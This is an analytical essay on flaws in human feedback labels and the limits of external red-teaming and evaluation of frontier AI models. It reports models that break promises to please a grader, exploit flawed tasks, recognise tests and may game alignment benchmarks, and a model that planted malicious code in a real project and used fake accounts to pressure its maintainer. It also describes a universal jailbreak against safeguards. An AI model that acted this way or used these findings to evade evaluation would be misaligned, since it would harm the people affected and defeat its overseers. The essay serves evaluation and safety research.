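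In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's described preference therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a test that involved falsifying records.

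The researchers also tested simple programming style choices where neither option was more honest. Late versions again followed the grader more than early ones on average, though not on every test. Other authorities' influence changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more obedient in general.

This is strong evidence that training can increase a model's tendency to please its grader. But the training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The grader was also automatic, not a group of human raters. A reward model that predicts human verdicts is an automatic grader too, so training with one could have the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

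Better labels may not be enough to make a model trained on human feedback honest. If raters consistently reward honesty, an honest model and one that optimizes only for a high score will give the same answers and receive the same rewards. They would differ only when the second model had evidence that nobody was scoring it.

### What better data collection can fix

Repeating questions is the check that takes the least work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even 5% of items would provide useful information. At that rate, someone who judges 1,000 comparisons would see 50 of them twice. Swapping the order of the answers the second time would also reveal a habit of choosing the first one. But repetition cannot reveal consistent misunderstandings.

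Screening raters can exclude people who don't read the answers, but the evidence that it improves agreement is weak. For InstructGPT, raters who had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed it. In the 2020 study of summaries, leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement did not help, but taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

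Whether it is fair to screen out raters who disagree with the researchers depends on why the developer asked for their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons: raters may extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide because the system will affect people like them. Screening makes sense for the first purpose, but for the third it removes the people whose disagreement the developer needed to hear.

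In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, filtering would mostly have removed permissive raters. Age, ethnicity, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so filtering probably would not have silenced one demographic group. But a rule that drops anyone who often votes against the majority will tend to drop members of any minority that sees a particular insult or danger differently. Before using a filter, a developer should compare the people it removes with those it keeps, and check which labels change.

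Keeping the spread of votes protects minority opinions better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both the average reward for an answer and how much people would disagree about it. On MultiPref, this raised the score for spotting pairs of answers that divided raters from 0.46 to 0.62, and the model predicted which answer people preferred just as well. The main drawback is that each comparison needs several raters, so a fixed budget covers fewer comparisons. The developer also has to decide how to handle divided cases, such as by sending them to a specialist or refusing whenever a substantial minority sees a danger.

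**Clearer questions** reduce the disagreement that comes from asking judges for too much at once. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. OpenAI stopped asking InstructGPT's raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate about how people would use the output, and asked instead about specific features, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. The extra questions take more time, and a list of specific features can leave out a danger that raters would have caught when answering the vague question. Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies, which show whether people disagree because of the instructions or because of their values.

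**Expert review** helps most with errors that ordinary raters cannot see, such as a wrong dose in medical advice. But experts are expensive, and they may apply different principles, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did. A developer could therefore have ordinary raters label most answers and send experts those on dangerous subjects, those the raters disagreed about, and a random sample of the rest to catch errors the raters share. As the GPT-4o update showed, experts cannot prevent a bad release if the developer gives their doubts less weight than users' ratings.

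When training uses written principles with AI feedback, an AI model makes many of the comparisons that people would otherwise make. People still choose the principles, but outsiders can read and criticise a written rule more easily than the unstated preferences of thousands of raters. AI judges are also cheap and fairly consistent. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated how well 900 answers supported users' control over their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score better than individual people did, with an alpha of 0.58 compared with 0.32.

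Part of that advantage comes from the noise in any one person's ratings, and the average person may be wrong. AI judges also have their own biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that AI models agreed with each other more than people did, possibly because they lack diversity. An AI judge that consistently misses one kind of danger, as ShieldGemma missed fraud, could also teach the model it trains to produce more of it. The developer still needs people to judge some of the answers the AI judge scored highly, and should keep those human verdicts out of training so they remain an independent check.

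## What external red teams and evaluators can and cannot certify

External red teams and evaluators have to judge millions of future uses of a model from a small sample of its behaviour. They can prove that a fault exists, and they can sometimes put an upper limit on how often it occurs under the conditions they tested. They can also check whether a developer's argument that risk is low is coherent. They cannot certify that a model is safe in general, because every result depends on the question asked, the version of the model, the tools and the time allowed.

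### From the question to the decision

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, METR (2026) tested its capabilities, particularly whether it could automate research and development, though Anthropic made the release decision. METR had ordinary API access and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and it ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it misread some nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

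In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

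This did not contradict METR's result, because METR had assessed what the model could do, not whether it would stay within its instructions.

OpenAI has tried to make the question explicit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims that a test can support, each of which needs a different *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry:

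- To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, even if this understates what some of the models can do.
- To show that safeguards work, they should mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

OpenAI also wants reports to state exactly which system the evaluators tested, how much computing they used, and how they checked for errors. These sensible requirements would make it easier to see what METR's 38 tasks did and did not establish. But the playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, the kind of problem UK AISI encountered.

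### How the setup changes the result

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, where length is how long the task takes a person. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. When METR's reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a developer had set a limit of 8 hours, whether the model exceeded it would have depended on whether those successes counted.

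Results also depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may process. When UK AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million in a simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at 100 million. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model could keep track of them. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the evaluators used a weak harness or stopped too early. A successful attempt is stronger evidence of what the model can do, provided that it did not cheat.

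Differences in method can also make models appear to differ. METR found 5 runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it used different infrastructure and procedures for detecting cheating, which may explain part of the fourfold difference. When METR moved its time horizon tests from one software framework to another, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup, which is the right remedy but takes more work.

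### What a clean result shows

Suppose evaluators run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time, which is approximately:

upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

If evaluators run 300 trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. That is weak reassurance about a widely used model, since a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures a day if people used it ten million times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

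The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 60%, the 1% limit applies to the failures they would notice, and the limit on all failures is 1% ÷ 0.6 = 1.7%. If the 60% is an estimate based on reviewers catching 12 of 20 planted failures, their true rate could be as low as 36%, which would raise the limit to about 2.8%.

Trials may not be independent either. Evaluators might reach 300 by running 30 prompts ten times each. If the model responds to a prompt nearly the same way every time, they have only about 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%.

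A more serious problem is that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently in use (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to hide its abilities. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition.

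If a model recognised 52% of its tests and behaved well in all of those, only 144 of 300 clean trials would be informative, and the limit would double to about 2%. The true limit could be higher still, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Cotra similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies publish.

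Small tests can also miss failures that are fairly common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of UK AISI's 43 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the test three times would have about a 50% chance of seeing no such actions. The most severe case was the attack on the software project. If that happens in 1 run out of 43, an evaluator who ran the test ten times would have a 79% chance of missing it.

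### Why expert searches are not random trials

A *red team* is a group that deliberately searches a system for dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards. Its members choose the prompts they think most likely to work, rather than drawing them at random. They learn from each failure and often try many variations on one idea. If 300 attempts fail, the system's failure rate in ordinary use is probably well below 1%, but the formula can't be used to estimate how far below. It also doesn't give an upper limit on the chance that a different expert with a better idea would succeed.

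When a red team does find problems, its success rate is equally hard to interpret. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed, the team has shown that a skilled attacker can get past the safeguards, which is what matters if the danger comes from skilled attackers. The 40% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations are dangerous.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack pattern that drew out prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. Testing with randomly chosen prompts would almost certainly have missed this pattern, and once someone publishes such a pattern, its rarity among ordinary prompts offers no protection.

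A red team that finds nothing should therefore report its effort instead of a failure rate. For example, it could report that four specialists with full access to the model spent 80 hours and did not defeat the safeguards. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $250 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI warns that a test with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger, so the budget should match that of the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

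### Estimating the faults nobody found

As with the ethics flags on conference papers, the overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The first team found 5 of the second team's 15, or a third. If it also found a third of all the faults, its 20 faults imply a total of 60:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

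One team found 20 faults and the other found 15, with 5 in common. Together they found 30 different faults out of an estimated 60 (20 × 15 ÷ 5), so about half remain unseen. The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. With 4 shared faults it would be 75, and with 7 it would be 43.

The formula's estimate is also too low if both teams search the same places. Suppose a model has 20 obvious faults and 100 obscure ones, and each team finds 80% of the obvious faults but 4% of the obscure ones. Each team finds 20 faults, and about 13 of them are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 31. Together the teams have found about 27 faults, so they would conclude that about 4 remain, when about 93 do.

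But if the teams divide the work, with one testing for biological dangers and the other for hacking, they will find few or no faults in common, and the estimate will be far too high or impossible to calculate. For the same reason, the reports of OpenAI's embedded assessors can't be used to make such an estimate. A developer could get one by giving two teams the same brief for part of their time and keeping their lists of faults separate until both had finished. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as the same fault, because ten phrasings of one jailbreak could otherwise be counted as ten faults.

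### Two investigations of the same model

Outsiders rarely publish separate assessments of the same behaviour, but both UK AISI and Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 attacked real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated UK AISI's original test in a simulation, analysed the model's reasoning, and asked it directly what the test allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

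XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that two investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they realised they were being evaluated.

This disagreement matters more for a release than the agreement does. The newer models' good behaviour should continue in ordinary use if training has improved them, but it may not if they have only become better at recognising tests. Evaluators could try to find out which explanation is right by making the test progressively harder to recognise. If the newer models behaved worse as they showed fewer signs of suspecting a test, better training would be an unlikely explanation for their clean results.

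Government institutes have also tested models together, as the American and British institutes did in 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Joint tests like these could directly measure how much evaluators agree if each institute ran the same tasks separately and recorded its conclusions before seeing the other's. If the institutes pool their work from the start, they may produce a better assessment, but it won't show how much the result depends on who did it.

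### When evaluators make mistakes

The UK AISI incident was possible partly because the institute had deliberately given models internet access, as was then standard in its cybersecurity tests. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions, some of which affected real external systems. The institute no longer allows internet access by default and has tightened its security and monitoring.

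Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents from a separate set of tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same evaluation partner had built all the tests involved. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

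Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for these incidents and found three of the four. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first stage that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again but no others of similar severity.

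The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but does not prove that it would catch nearly all such incidents. A search that catches only 47% of them would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so the search may have been better at finding similar ones. Planting new, varied incidents among the transcripts would have been a stronger test.

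Evaluators' mistakes also make a model's behaviour easier to excuse. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then later backed away from this claim. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it continued once there were signs that they were real.

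Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5's claims that its targets were not real were often unjustified. Suspicion of a test therefore weakens a clean result more than a bad one, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects it is being watched has less reason to behave well when nobody is watching.

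### Judging a developer's argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly examine whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions, instead of searching for new faults. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at covert action, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. A reviewer has to judge each claim and then decide how much of the conclusion would still hold if one of them were false.

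METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews it published between March and November, but it repeatedly objected to the reasoning:

| Review | Risk that METR considered | METR's overall view | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The model may recognise tests, and little evidence limits its abilities |
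| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to show this |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July | Probably low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of 15 July | Low | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

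METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed eight ways in which Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe, such as inserting hidden weaknesses into code or corrupting the training data of its successors. METR agreed with Anthropic that five of them added little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. If that claim is false, clean results from those tests are much less reassuring.

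Anthropic's private answers changed some of METR's opinions. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections had been that Anthropic did not state clearly enough, ideally in testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The review therefore improved Anthropic's argument, but Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use, which had brought no major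 incidents, and nobody has such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

The May review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the survey would have appeared to rule the possibility out.

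Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that questioning only the people with worrying answers could bias the result, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It expected Anthropic to correct this, so it dropped one significant and one minor objection from its updated review.

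METR still considered the survey poor evidence. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion, as did months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

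These two judgments are compatible, but people could easily quote only the first. A reviewer can believe that a model is probably harmless because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and also that the developer could not tell whether a more capable model was dangerous. As models become more capable, the first judgment loses its basis and the second becomes more important.

METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports this concern. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Someone who asked only whether risk was low would have seen no change since May.

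### Access and evidence

METR had much more access for the November review than for the October one because it was also measuring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the extra access did not produce a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

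Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that outside evaluators' results are useful now that companies have promised them access. Evaluators who work on site and have thousands of documents may still be unable to tell a safe model from a dangerous one if nobody has agreed on which signs of danger to look for in those documents.

Access to a model yields evidence when evaluators can use it to try to disprove a specific claim. For example, a developer could state in advance that its model cannot complete a certain kind of covert task even with the best available harness, and evaluators could then try to prove the developer wrong. Cotra considers the science of loss of control immature and notes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead. That is a good reason to start with narrower claims, such as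 that a particular safeguard withstands a particular attack.

### Testing too late or too early

Apollo Research considers it too late to test only the final version of a model. It says such tests could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. It also points to models' ability to recognise tests.

According to Apollo Research, a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues its own goals, escapes detection only if it hides its actions competently and its reasoning is unreadable. Apollo says that testing earlier versions is useful if they reveal something the final version conceals, for example because an earlier version schemes clumsily. The extra tests add little if scheming is easy to detect in the final version, and they don't help if it is undetectable throughout training.

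Nobody yet knows how often earlier versions are more revealing than later ones. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3, the tendency to please the grader was strongest in late versions, so testing earlier ones revealed a trend but nothing that later ones concealed. The case for early testing is stronger for harm that happens during development, since testing the final version would be too late to prevent it.

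Results can also be out of date by the time they appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents inside four companies between 16 February and 16 March, but came out in May. The October and November reviews covered models that Anthropic had in July. The delay matters because an AI developer may have a more capable model in use before the review of the previous one is finished.

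UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a system's life, with certain events triggering a new test. These include a model exceeding the previous best performance during training, a developer adding tools such as web search, and outside researchers finding new ways to draw out a model's abilities. Under these rules, an evaluator's finding would apply to the tested system until one of the events occurred. This is more useful than an expiry date, because a model can change a great deal in a week or hardly at all in six months.

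### Which findings changed a release?

There is little public evidence that outside findings change releases. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, Belfer Center, November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. It classifies 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might involve a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

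Of those findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of significant findings that were counted as having no response. The researchers counted a response only if the company had published it and explicitly connected it to the finding, so they would have missed problems that were fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Some findings may also have concerned models that the company had already replaced. But outsiders can't give companies credit for fixes they can't see, and a company that wanted to show it listens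 could easily publish a list of them.

When outsiders have clearly changed something, it has mostly been a document or a method. METR's objections led Anthropic to revise its arguments, and OpenAI revised part of its method for gpt-oss after outside review. But OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite expert testers' doubts.

Incidents may have had more influence than reviews. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026. UK AISI's tests exposed one of that year's incidents, but Anthropic found others by searching its own records, so it is hard to say how much outside evaluators contributed to the slowdown.

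Some decisions may also not be public. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes a US government framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. Almost nobody outside the government knows what it contains, although officials gave 132 pages of records to the campaign group Protect Democracy after a legal request. If the government has used this framework to delay a model because of an evaluator's finding, the decision may have left no public record for the Belfer Center's researchers to count.
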